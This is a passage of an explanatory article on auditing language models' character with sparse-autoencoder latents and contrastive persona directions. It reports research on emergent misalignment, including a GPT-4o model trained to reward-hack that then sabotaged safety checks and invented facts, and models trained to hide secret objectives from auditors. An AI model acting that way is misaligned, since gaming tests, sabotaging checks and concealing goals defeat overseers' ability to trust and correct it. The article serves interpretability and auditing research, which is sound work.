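| #269 | Scathing review | Snide reviews of entertainment and other experiences |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Reflective prose and dialogue in the first person |

Only one of the ten latents clearly matches malice. Six relate to sarcasm, directly or loosely, even though the judge's score excluded obviously satirical answers. The four most similar to one another, #89, #31, #55 and #340, are all about sarcasm, but Wang and colleagues consider them separate latents because their directions are distinct enough. Someone building a contrastive direction for these models would probably have chosen "evil" as the trait and might never have thought of sarcastic advice.

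"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that GPT-4o learned many characters from its original training text, and that wrong answers are easier to predict if the speaker is malicious or sarcastic. Fine-tuning on wrong answers would then strengthen that character, along with the rest of its behavior. As a test, steering the original GPT-4o with latent #10 improved its prediction of the training answers in every set of wrong advice and worsened it in nearly every set of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice could therefore reduce the loss just by making latent #10 more active.

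### What the readings showed

The rise in a latent's mean activation can serve as a readout of a whole model. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the rise in latent #10 separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones. The choice of prompts made little difference, though prompts designed to bring out misalignment worked better than ordinary instructions. For the best latents, the activations on a single one of the 44 prompts were usually enough to tell whether a model was misaligned.

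The misaligned models provide the weaker evidence here, because latent #10 was chosen from a ranking based on nine of them and so had to rise in them on average. The models trained on correct answers were not used in the ranking. Many latents might have risen after any fine-tuning, but latent #10 rose less in every one of these models than in the misaligned ones, which suggests that it tracks something about the wrong answers. The result concerns averages over whole models, so it does not establish that the latent can pick out a single bad answer.

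Latent #10 did not track every kind of misaligned output, so a low reading is not enough to show that a model's answers are acceptable. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on mathematics, code and general answers written by people, some of it chosen for its errors. After only 5 to 10 training steps, some of these models produced misaligned answers mixed with a lot of garbled text, but latent #10 was not very active. The researchers think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. The flawed data made the models only slightly worse than the good data did, and the misaligned answers were milder and often barely coherent. When the researchers excluded models that produced too much incoherent text, less than 1% of answers were misaligned.

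The other latents give some information about the type of misalignment. Obviously wrong advice tended to activate the latents for satire (#31) and sarcasm in fiction (#55), while subtly wrong advice tended to activate understatement (#249). Steering with latent #10 produced more recommendations to break the law but no more factual errors, whereas steering with #31 could produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously wrong advice also gave more absurd answers, and steering with #55 produced absurdity more readily than steering with any other latent. This part of the study used one model per dataset, and no model's pattern of bad behavior matched that of any single latent.

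#### Five percent bad data

Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000 to find out how much bad data it takes to misalign a model. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or once 75% of the code was insecure. At 5%, or 300 bad examples, the misalignment score was still 0% for both, but latent #10 was already substantially more active. The sarcasm latents also changed smoothly with the share of bad data, but they were less useful for detecting it.

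This is the best evidence in the study that a latent can give early warning. But some of the latent's lead may come from how the researchers measured behavior. The score counts only answers rated 4 or 5, so a model could become somewhat nastier without changing it, while any change in a latent's strength affects the mean. In a broader evaluation of the models trained on code, the tendency to write vulnerable code also rose above its normal level before the other kinds of misbehavior did, so testing directly for the behavior in the training data might also have given early warning. Latent #10 would still have had an advantage, because nobody needed to know which kind of bad data to test for. It also rose in a GPT-4o model that was trained to cheat on coding tests and scored 0% on the 44 prompts.

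The reading could also stay elevated after the behavior had improved. When the researchers trained the insecure-code model on 120 to 140 examples of good data, its misalignment nearly disappeared, falling to 0.1% of answers with secure code and 0.5% with correct health advice. But after the health advice, latent #10 did not return to its original level. The remaining activity may be harmless, or it may reflect a tendency that the 44 prompts no longer bring out. *Conditional misalignment* describes a model that also seemed aligned until a prompt resembled its old training data.

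### What a ranking by increase can miss

The search works only if the top 1,000 latents include the ones that cause the behavior. Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who both worked on the original study, later pointed out in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025) that the latents that change most need not cause the behavior, so the cutoff may discard some that do. The ranks in the table support this, since none of the nine latents that rose most is among the final ten, but #573 is.

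The ranking also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing instead use attribution, which needs one model that sometimes gives a bad answer to a prompt and sometimes a good one. For a latent with direction *d*, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

*δ* = −(*g* · *d*)((*a* − *ā*) · *d*)

Here *a* is the token's activation, *ā* is the average activation over many prompts, and *g* is the gradient, which describes how small changes in *a* affect the loss on a given answer. The attribution is high if the activation extends further than usual along the latent's direction and this makes the answer more likely. It approximates how much the loss would change if the researchers reset the projection to its average value. The approximation needs only one gradient for all two million latents, whereas measuring the change directly would take a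 separate run of the model for each.

They averaged the attribution over the prompt's tokens and subtracted the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one. With 35 pairs of answers from a model fine-tuned on wrong health information, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer the model toward or away from misalignment than the top 100 by increase in activation. Ranking by attribution requires some supervision, because someone has to sort the answers into good and bad first, much as for a contrastive direction.

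Vetter and colleagues found a similar weakness when they repeated the search on four open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, using other researchers' published SAEs. They compared each misaligned model with a version fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, rather than with the original model, to cancel out changes caused by the subject alone. Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases in activation were unrelated to alignment and concerned things like particular tokens or the layout of a conversation. The size of a latent's increase did not correlate with how strongly it steered the model.

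Human judgment partly made up for this. Vetter and colleagues read descriptions of the latents and picked 126 that suggested traits or behaviors such as jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training), manipulation and sarcasm. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when used for steering. In three of the models, they also steered with latents drawn at random from the same top 200, trying several strengths for each. At the most effective strengths, the random latents produced 0.06 to 0.2% misaligned answers on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6% for the chosen ones. The ranking reduced the number of candidates, but most of the selection depended on someone recognizing a suspicious description, so they could easily have missed a relevant latent whose description sounded innocent.

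One latent in the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, closely resembles OpenAI's toxic-persona latent. It activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" character. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, whereas fine-tuning made at most 35% misaligned.

Searching only for latents that became more active also misses those that fine-tuning weakened. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, Dupré la Tour applied the same procedure to the 1,000 latents whose activation fell most. Several of the most important relate to giving advice or answering questions. The latent with the largest drop is most active where the assistant's reply begins in a chat. When its direction was added back, every misaligned model gave fewer than 1% misaligned answers and fewer than 1% incoherent ones.

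But subtracting the directions of such latents from the original GPT-4o often did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that these latents protect against misalignment, whereas latents such as #10 produce it. A readout based only on a toxic persona could therefore fail to detect that a model has lost some of its helpful character without becoming malicious.

### An easy case for the method

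Wang and colleagues describe their study as a relatively straightforward audit because they knew what misbehavior to look for, it showed up without much sampling, a judge model could easily recognize it, and prompts that brought it out already existed. They also compared models before and after brief fine-tuning on narrow data, so the activations remained similar enough for one dictionary to fit both, and misalignment was likely to be among the largest changes.

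A developer checking a new chatbot would have few of these advantages. Full post-training is much longer and changes many behaviors at once, so a harmful change might rank far below thousands of harmless ones. The dictionary might also fit the final model less well. For such cases, Wang and colleagues suggest crosscoders, a type of SAE trained on the activations of both models together. When they ranked latents by activations on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the four strongest persona latents were among the top 100. They still needed the prompts to test what the latents did.

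They also write that SAEs let them make progress "more quickly" than simpler kinds of representation engineering, which include contrastive directions. They base this on their experience and did not measure how long each approach took or how well it worked. As they acknowledge, Soligo and colleagues used a simpler method in 2025 to find a direction for emergent misalignment, taking the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding that direction made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

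## Finding traits that nobody thought to test for

Wang and colleagues knew that their models were misaligned before they searched the dictionary. A developer checking a new model usually doesn't know what to look for, and can't use the contrastive method until somebody names a trait. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are most useful in this situation. They accept that an SAE may be a poor tool for detecting or steering a concept chosen in advance, but consider it a powerful tool for discovering which concepts matter.

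### The argument for searching a dictionary

Peng and colleagues were responding to two large evaluations in 2025 that found simpler methods beat SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. The evaluations started from a concept, such as basketball players, and measured how well an SAE could detect it in text or steer a model toward it. SAEs had done well in tasks where researchers started with a question and used the SAE to find the concept that answered it.

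One of these tasks was to find which properties of a news headline predict how many readers engage with it. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. This produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model directly or using older methods of text analysis, and human raters found them more helpful. An "unknown" concept can be an ordinary one like surprise, because a researcher may not know in advance that it attracts clicks.

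Peng and colleagues suggest why sparse autoencoders could do badly at detection but well at search. A reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a detector that uses only latents is at a disadvantage. Mistakes matter less in a search. A latent that misses half of the headlines about protests can still lead a researcher to consider protest as a hypothesis. The researcher can then label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis on those labels, without the latent.

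This reasoning is plausible, but a model's character is harder to search than a set of headlines. Each headline came with a number for the latents to predict, and an auditor has no numbers for misbehavior that nobody has noticed. The nearest substitute is whether an activation came from the model before or after fine-tuning, but a latent that predicts this may reflect anything that training changed. The argument also holds only if the dictionary contains the trait, other methods are worse at suggesting candidates, and someone can check the candidates.

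### Searching without the misalignment test

Wang and colleagues first ranked the latents using 44 prompts that tend to bring out misalignment. They called this an unfair advantage, and checked how much it had helped by repeating the ranking with only the fine-tuning data. They ran 100 random examples from each of the nine bad datasets through the original and fine-tuned models, then ranked the latents by their average increase in activation.

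| Latent | Rank on the 44 prompts | Rank on the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcasm/satire | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 47 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 73 |
| Understatement | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 316 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | Outside the top 1,000 |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 795 |
| Miscellaneous fiction/narration | 401 | 573 |
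| First-person narrative | 573 | Outside the top 1,000 |

Someone reading the latents' descriptions from the top of the new list would have reached the toxic persona and three kinds of sarcasm within the first 73 of 2.1 million latents. This is the best evidence from OpenAI that a search can find a relevant persona without a test for the behavior. Two of the ten latents would have missed the cutoff for steering, but neither was among the most important.

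The search was still easier than a real audit, because eight of the nine datasets contained obviously wrong answers, such as telling someone never to see a doctor. A person could have found the problem by reading a few examples. The latents added a hint that training on such answers would strengthen a toxic character, which is much less obvious from advice about cars or health. Wang and colleagues say they don't know how well an unsupervised approach would then identify which of the listed latents cause misbehavior.

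The GPT-4o model that learned to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the 44 prompts, so the standard test found nothing. Wang and colleagues trained it on 6,000 coding answers that altered the tests, skipped them or hardcoded the expected results. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Other evaluations showed that after this training, the model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it didn't have, removed safety checks that got in the way of a goal, and made up facts about events after its training data ended.

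The toxic-persona latent was more active in this model than in one trained on honest solutions, though less active than in the models trained on bad advice or insecure code. An auditor monitoring the latent would have had a reason to investigate. But the researchers had found the latent by studying a known kind of misalignment, so this was an existing readout that happened to respond to a new problem. Activation along a persona vector for malice might have risen too, but they did not test one.

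Finding latents specific to the cheating model again required tests for particular behaviors. The researchers took the 100 latents whose activation rose most on prompts from the three further evaluations, and steered with them. A latent for deception was the second most effective at producing false answers about tools, and one for descriptions of crimes was the most effective at producing sabotage of safety checks. The toxic-persona latent increased sabotage and made-up facts but not false answers about tools. Monitoring it could have revealed that there was a problem, but it would have been a poor guide to what kind.

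### Character that a model loses

A search can also find good traits that a model has lost. OpenAI gave the name "assistant persona" to latent #-1, whose activation fell most in the misaligned models. Restoring any one of several latents could realign the models, but only this one did so without making the answers less coherent.

On web pages, the latent was most active on instructional and explanatory writing, much of it aimed at consumers, which did not make its label obvious. OpenAI connected it with the assistant by looking at chats, where it was more active than any other latent on the token that opens the assistant's reply. When the model answered the same questions once as the assistant and once as a user, latent #-1 ranked ninth among the latents that were more active in the assistant's answers. OpenAI then steered the model with the latent's direction and had GPT-5 describe the results.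 GPT-5 described the answers as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when the direction was added and "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when it was subtracted.

Seven of the ten latents that best realigned the models concern answers, advice or explanations. The other three concern sad news, quotations in official announcements, and formal legal or financial documents. An auditor could easily have guessed that a misaligned model would give worse advice, but few would have thought to test whether it had become less like a sad news report. It is still unclear why restoring that latent should help.

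Two of the ten had the 860th- and 950th-largest drops, so more latents of this kind may lie beyond the cutoff of 1,000. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt any new persona partly suppresses its default one. If so, a drop in the assistant persona would be a useful sign of an unanticipated change of character, because nobody would have to guess what the new character was. But a developer who deliberately gave a model a new style might cause the same drop.

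### Audits with a hidden behavior

Researchers can test a search more directly by training a model to misbehave in secret and asking others to find out how. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective, trained it to conceal this, and had four teams investigate it without telling them what to look for. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective. According to Wang and colleagues, some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behavior and trace it to the training data.

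This is evidence that an SAE can help people find something nobody has described to them. It is weak evidence of how much an SAE helps, because the auditors also had other techniques, and one model and four teams are too few to separate each technique's contribution.

Sheshadri and colleagues made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviors, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and growing defensiveness about the dignity of inanimate objects. Half of the models learned from example conversations, and half from documents describing the behavior. The researchers then trained all of them further not to confess. The agent could chat with every model, and in each condition it had at most one additional tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses,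 and a judge model counted the investigation as successful if any of them was right. The agent repeated each investigation 16 times.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations. Adding an SAE helped little on any type of model. The best tool used a second language model to write many text openings, which the model under study then continued outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without access to the model's activations.

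The SAE did make a large difference in one case. Some models had learned to be skeptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. For one of these models, the agent found the behavior in 1 of 16 investigations with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. The tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the agent followed these up with questions about policy. Two of the methods that used a second language model to write prompts found the behavior in 15 of 16.

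These results are evidence against the assumption that other methods are worse at suggesting candidates, but they don't test the procedure that worked for OpenAI. The SAE tool showed which latents were most active on 50 general prompts. It did not rank latents by how much they had changed from the original model, so the agent had to pick out the hidden behavior from everything else the model was representing. Haiku 4.5 is also a fairly small model, and a more capable agent might make better use of the same information.

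The benchmark also tested contrastive directions, but used them to steer the model rather than to read its traits. In one condition, the researchers steered the model along an honesty direction to try to make it reveal its secret. The success rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the steered models often falsely admitted to misbehavior and sent the agent after false leads. Another direction came from the difference between openings that tend to produce confessions and ordinary openings. Adding it helped with 8 of the 14 behaviors. A contrastive direction can therefore help find an unanticipated trait if it represents something that would lead the model to reveal that trait, such as a willingness to confess.

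*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, by Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), also casts doubt on the special value of a dictionary. They gave pairs of models the same 1,000 prompts from real users and used two methods to find differences between the answers. In the first, a language model described the differences in each pair of answers, and software grouped them into recurring patterns. In the second, they ran the answers through a separate model with an SAE attached and picked out the latents whose frequency differed most. The methods were about equally good at predicting differences in new answers and at finding interesting ones.

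The SAE method and the language model both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice had become harmful. Only the language model detected that the fine-tuned model's answers had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method often described differences by their smallest parts. For example, when a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the SAE method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

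Neither method found that another model had learned to assume its users were female. That assumption rarely affected what the model wrote, and the SAE was applied to the model's answers rather than its activations, so it could not detect anything the answers left out. Kempf and colleagues think that access to the model's internals might have revealed the assumption. The comparison therefore shows that an SAE has little advantage when the trait is visible in text. It does not show whether an SAE applied to the model's own activations would find traits that rarely appear in text, which is where it ought to help most.

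Researchers can also compare models without a dictionary or finished answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens and lists the tokens whose scores changed most. These changes can appear even on text unrelated to the new behavior. Someone still has to work out what kind of character would favor those tokens.

### False alarms among 2.1 million latents

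The size of a dictionary makes a search more likely to include the right latent and also more likely to turn up the wrong ones. Suppose that a researcher flags every latent whose mean activation rises by an amount that chance would produce only one time in a thousand. This would be a strict standard for a single readout. For OpenAI's dictionary, it gives

2,100,000 × 0.001 = 2,100

flagged latents even if fine-tuning changed nothing. If ten latents really mattered and the test caught them all, they would make up 10 of 2,110, or about one in 200.

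The researcher could raise the threshold. To expect only one false alarm in the whole dictionary, the false-alarm rate must be one in 2.1 million. If chance variation follows a normal distribution, a latent must then rise by 4.9 standard errors (the typical size of a chance fluctuation in the mean), compared with 3.1 for a rate of 0.1%. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so detecting the same rise at the stricter threshold takes (4.9/3.1)² ≈ 2.5 times as many prompts.

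That would be manageable, but the calculation is optimistic. A latent is zero on nearly all tokens, so one unusual passage can dominate its mean, and large chance increases are probably more common than a normal distribution predicts. A ranking also produces 1,000 candidates for any model, including a harmless one, so the ranks alone don't show whether anything is wrong.

More data also can't remove changes that are real but irrelevant. Training a model on car-maintenance advice will probably strengthen latents for engines and list formatting, however many prompts the researcher uses. Control models trained on good answers in the same subject, like those in Vetter and colleagues' search, help rule these latents out. If a latent rises equally in the control and the model being studied, it is probably responding to the subject or the format.

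Repeating the training also reduces chance findings. If the false alarm rate is 0.1% for each of two models, a given latent has a one-in-a-million chance of being a false alarm in both. That leaves about two false alarms in the whole dictionary instead of 2,100. This assumes the errors are independent, which is not quite true if the researcher uses the same prompts and the same original model for both comparisons.

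It is hard to choose a control for a trait that nobody has anticipated. Correct advice was a natural choice for OpenAI because its researchers knew that the other models had been trained on wrong advice. A developer who has trained a chatbot on hundreds of datasets could leave out one at a time, but this would be expensive and would still require guessing which datasets to examine.

### Missing, divided and unrecognized traits

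A search can't find a latent that the dictionary lacks. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) measured how often this might happen by creating artificial activations from a known set of features. Three of the four types of SAE they tested recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

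Real activations could be easier or harder to break down than artificial ones, and nobody has a list of a real model's features to check against. On real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they fixed the latents' directions or activation patterns at random. The random versions scored 0.87 on the interpretability of their latents, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and came equally close on tests of detecting and editing concepts. Sensible labels may therefore overstate how much a dictionary has learned about the model. This doesn't undermine the evidence for the toxic-persona latent, which changed GPT-4o's behavior in both directions, but it is a good reason not to treat the absence of a suspicious latent as a sign that a model is safe.

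OpenAI's fixed dictionary also can't represent a trait that first formed during fine-tuning, but a crosscoder could, because it learns from both versions of the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) recommends crosscoders as a first step in finding "unknown unknowns" in new models, which researchers must follow with other tests. But according to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to recover the subtle changes that narrow fine-tuning produces, which are the changes that caused emergent misalignment.

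A trait may also be present but divided among many latents. Suppose fine-tuning shifts a model's activations along one direction, which the dictionary represents as an equal mixture of 25 orthogonal latents. Each latent then captures 1/√25, or one-fifth, of the shift. If the whole shift is five standard errors and each latent is equally noisy, each rises by only one standard error, far below the 4.9 required when searching 2.1 million latents. A contrastive direction that pointed along the whole shift would detect it easily.

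Real latents overlap and capture different amounts of a trait, so the toxic persona, where one latent captured much of the trait, may be an unusually favorable case. Sarcasm in OpenAI's models was spread across more latents, with four of the final ten representing different forms of it. Someone looking at any one of those four alone would have underestimated how much sarcasm had increased.

Even when a search flags a relevant latent, someone has to recognize what it means. One of Sheshadri and colleagues' models cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the test cases. The SAE tool found a good clue, a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. The agent also misinterpreted evidence from black-box tools. Summaries of one model's conversations described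 its enthusiasm growing from turn to turn, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

This weakens Peng and colleagues' point that people can check a concept after a search suggests it. Checking whether headlines about protests attract more readers only requires labeling the headlines. To check whether a latent for programming formats reflects a bad trait, someone has to guess the trait and then devise situations in which it would show. Wang and colleagues leave open whether latents could help people write such tests.

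### Naming hundreds of characters at once

Supporters of the contrastive method can reply that a long enough list of traits removes the need to guess the right one. Lu and colleagues tried something close to this for the Assistant Axis. They and Claude Sonnet 4 listed 275 roles, from gamers and consultants to oracles, ghosts and hive minds. Claude wrote five instructions for each role, and the researchers combined these with the same 240 questions to collect 1,200 answers per role from each of three open models. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model in its normal character.

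A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had fully adopted the role, partly adopted it while still describing itself as an AI, or not adopted it. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the answers, producing one vector for full performances and another for partial ones. They kept only vectors based on at least ten answers, which left 377 to 463 per model.

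The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which a set of vectors differ. The researchers subtracted the average role vector from every role vector and found the unit vector *u* that maximizes

Σ ((*vᵢ* − *v̄*) · *u*)²

where *vᵢ* is the vector for role *i* and *v̄* is the average. This *u* is the first component, the line along which the roles are most spread out. The second is the line at right angles to the first with the most remaining spread, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles.

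The first component was much the same in all three models, and the roles' positions along it had a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The models' normal character was almost at the consultants' end. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from that end, whereas on the other leading components it was at least 0.27 from either end. Later components were harder to interpret and differed more between models.

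The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as a contrastive direction by subtracting the average of the fully adopted roles from the average of the normal answers. At each model's middle layer, the axis's cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71. They recommend the subtraction for new models because the first component might represent something else.

OpenAI's search and this study both found likeness to an assistant, using different methods on different models. Lu and colleagues were looking for the assistant's place among the roles, but their component analysis used only the role vectors, so likeness to an assistant was not guaranteed to be the main difference between them. The readouts also seem to have similar opposites. Subtracting latent #-1 made GPT-4o whimsical, and steering Llama and Gemma far enough from the assistant end of the axis made them write in a mystical,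 poetic style. Nobody has measured both readouts in one model, so the agreement is loose, but it suggests that a broad enough list of roles can reveal some of the same structure as a sparse autoencoder's dictionary.

A long list of traits would also have included sarcasm, the trait that was easiest to overlook in OpenAI's misaligned models, even if nobody had suspected it. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, the list included "sarcastic", which in Llama was one of the five traits least similar to the model's normal character. Because such a list is short compared with a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce only 240 × 0.001 = 0.24 false alarms on average, so a researcher could take every alarm seriously.

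The list still depends on what its writers think of. Lu and colleagues say that theirs is probably incomplete and likely misses some dimensions of character, and that the models performed some roles imperfectly. An unlisted trait can show up if it resembles a mixture of listed ones, as scornful bad advice might resemble sarcasm combined with irresponsibility. But if the trait's direction is at right angles to all the listed vectors, the projections onto them will stay the same however strong the trait becomes.

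On 18,777 ordinary answers, the role components accounted for only 19.4 to 33.6% of the variation in the models' activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest mostly reflects the subject and grammar of the answers. That is probably true, but the rest could also include directions for traits that none of the roles displayed.

Reducing the list to a few components loses more information. A component ranks high if many roles differ along it, so a dangerous trait that only two or three roles share may contribute almost nothing to the leading components. For example, the angel and the demon are about equally far from the assistant on the axis, so the axis doesn't show the difference between them. An auditor who kept all the separate vectors could compare a model with each role directly, but would have hundreds of readings to interpret.

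Even with a long list of traits or a large dictionary of latents, finding a trait still requires the right prompts. One behavior in Sheshadri and colleagues' benchmark was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. None of the tools that used the model's internals helped the agent find it. A tool that had the model write user messages did much better, because the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then asked for feedback as someone from Anthropic and as someone from another laboratory, and saw that the responses differed.

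## How accurately each readout detects a trait already named

To test how well a named trait can be detected, researchers can build a contrastive direction for it, look for a matching latent, and compare how well each separates responses that show the trait from responses that don't. Detection only requires reading the activations, whereas steering changes them. A direction can work well for one and poorly for the other, so successful steering doesn't show that a readout is accurate.

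The largest comparisons cover general concepts and classification tasks rather than character. In these, contrastive directions and other supervised methods outperform latents, but the advantage is small when researchers use labeled examples to choose the latent. There is less evidence on character, and no study appears to have tested a persona latent and a persona vector as detectors of the same trait in the same model.

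### Measuring detection

Researchers usually report accuracy as an AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen example with the trait than to a randomly chosen example without it. A detector that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Suppose three flattering responses have readings of 8, 6 and 3, and three plain ones have readings of 5, 2 and 1. There are nine ways to pair a flattering response with a plain one. The flattering response has the higher reading in eight of them, all except the pair of 3 and 5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

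The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing readouts that use different scales. But anyone monitoring a model has to pick a threshold, and a readout with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds monitoring needs. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers deception, sycophancy and high-stakes situations, therefore also reports the share of real cases its probes catch when they wrongly flag 1% of the other examples.

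### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested about a dozen methods on two Google chat models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the published, automatically generated descriptions of latents in Gemma Scope, a collection of ready-made SAEs for these models.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote responses that incorporated it. The negative examples were the Gemma model's normal answers to other instructions. Each method could learn from 144 examples, half of them positive, and the researchers tested it on about 72 others. The test also included harder negatives, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in a different sense. For a concept about banking, such a response might mention a river bank.

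Wu and colleagues used the training examples to build a contrastive direction, which they call "difference-in-means", and to fit a linear probe. They tested the SAE using the latent whose description had supplied the concept.

In a separate experiment, the researchers steered the models with the same directions. A judge model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The researchers combined these with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. The results below are averages over the four layers.

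| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive direction | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE latent chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The three best detectors did not differ significantly. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' method, which trains a single direction for both detection and steering. The linear probe was about as accurate as the contrastive direction but was one of the worst methods for steering. Using labeled examples to choose a latent greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse.

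Prompting refers to a different method in each column. For detection, a language model read the text and rated how strongly the concept was present. This was nearly as accurate as the best readouts, so a readout may add little accuracy over a judge model when a trait is plainly visible in what a model writes.

Word counts also did well, which suggests that part of the task was easy. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a supervised method could gain some accuracy by learning to tell the two writers apart. Choosing a latent by its description doesn't use the training examples, so that method could not benefit from this shortcut. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the harder negatives, which limits the problem, but the supervised methods' scores may still be somewhat inflated.

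### Why an automatic label handicaps a latent

AxBench tested each latent on text that GPT-4o-mini had written to match the latent's description. If the description was wrong, the latent was tested on a concept it did not represent. This error did not affect the contrastive direction, because the direction was derived from text based on the same description.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that identified examples associated with Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A test based on that description would have used text about researchers from any country, so the latent would probably have done badly.

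Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAE did poorly partly because the descriptions they used tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. To test the SAE more fairly, they searched the dictionary for the latent with the highest AUROC on the 144 training examples. This raised the average AUROC on the test examples from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap with the contrastive direction. The dictionary therefore contained a fairly accurate latent for most concepts, and the main difficulty was finding it.

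Finding a single latent with labeled examples takes the same examples as building a contrastive direction, and the contrastive direction was still slightly more accurate. A researcher who already has those examples therefore gains no accuracy by looking for a single latent. A single latent also doesn't always match the concept. *MAxBench* (2026), which also uses labeled examples to choose latents, tunes the number of latents per concept.

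The AUROC could also be unfair to latents because they are so often zero. Suppose a latent is active on 40% of the positive examples and on none of the negatives. The other 60% of the positives tie with the negatives at zero, and each tie counts as half a win, so the AUROC is

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7

This is close to the average for latents chosen by description. Such a latent could be valuable when real cases are rare, because it would never raise a false alarm, but Wu and colleagues' results don't support this defense. They repeated the test with 3,600 more negative examples, so that only about 1% were positive, and chose the best threshold for each method. The latents still did poorly, and the order of the methods hardly changed.

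### The 2026 reply concerns steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underrated SAEs. They claim in the full title that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but they report only steering results, which do not challenge AxBench's detection scores.

They replaced the automatic descriptions with tags people had given their posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, including cooking, law and sports. They measured the share of a post's tokens on which each latent was active, and used this to predict the post's tags. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed latents that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches between a latent and a tag. They then steered Gemma 2 9B with those latents and scored the answers with AxBench's rubric.

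On several forums, the latents steered about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, did in AxBench, though prompting still worked better. In AxBench, LoRA scored 0.58 to 0.60 on this model and the contrastive direction scored 0.16 to 0.32, so well-labeled latents may steer considerably better than contrastive directions. But Jørgensen and Hansen did not test contrastive directions on their topics, which seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on topics from the automatic descriptions.

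Jørgensen and Hansen's method relies on detection to choose latents. Removing the filter for latents that affect the output made little difference, so latents that were good at predicting a tag were usually good at steering too. Wu and colleagues found no such benefit from choosing latents by their accuracy. One possible reason is that they needed a latent for every concept on a fixed list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep the topics that the dictionary captured best. Someone monitoring a model for flattery has the same constraint as Wu and colleagues, because they can't switch to a trait with a better latent.

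### When labels are scarce, lopsided or wrong

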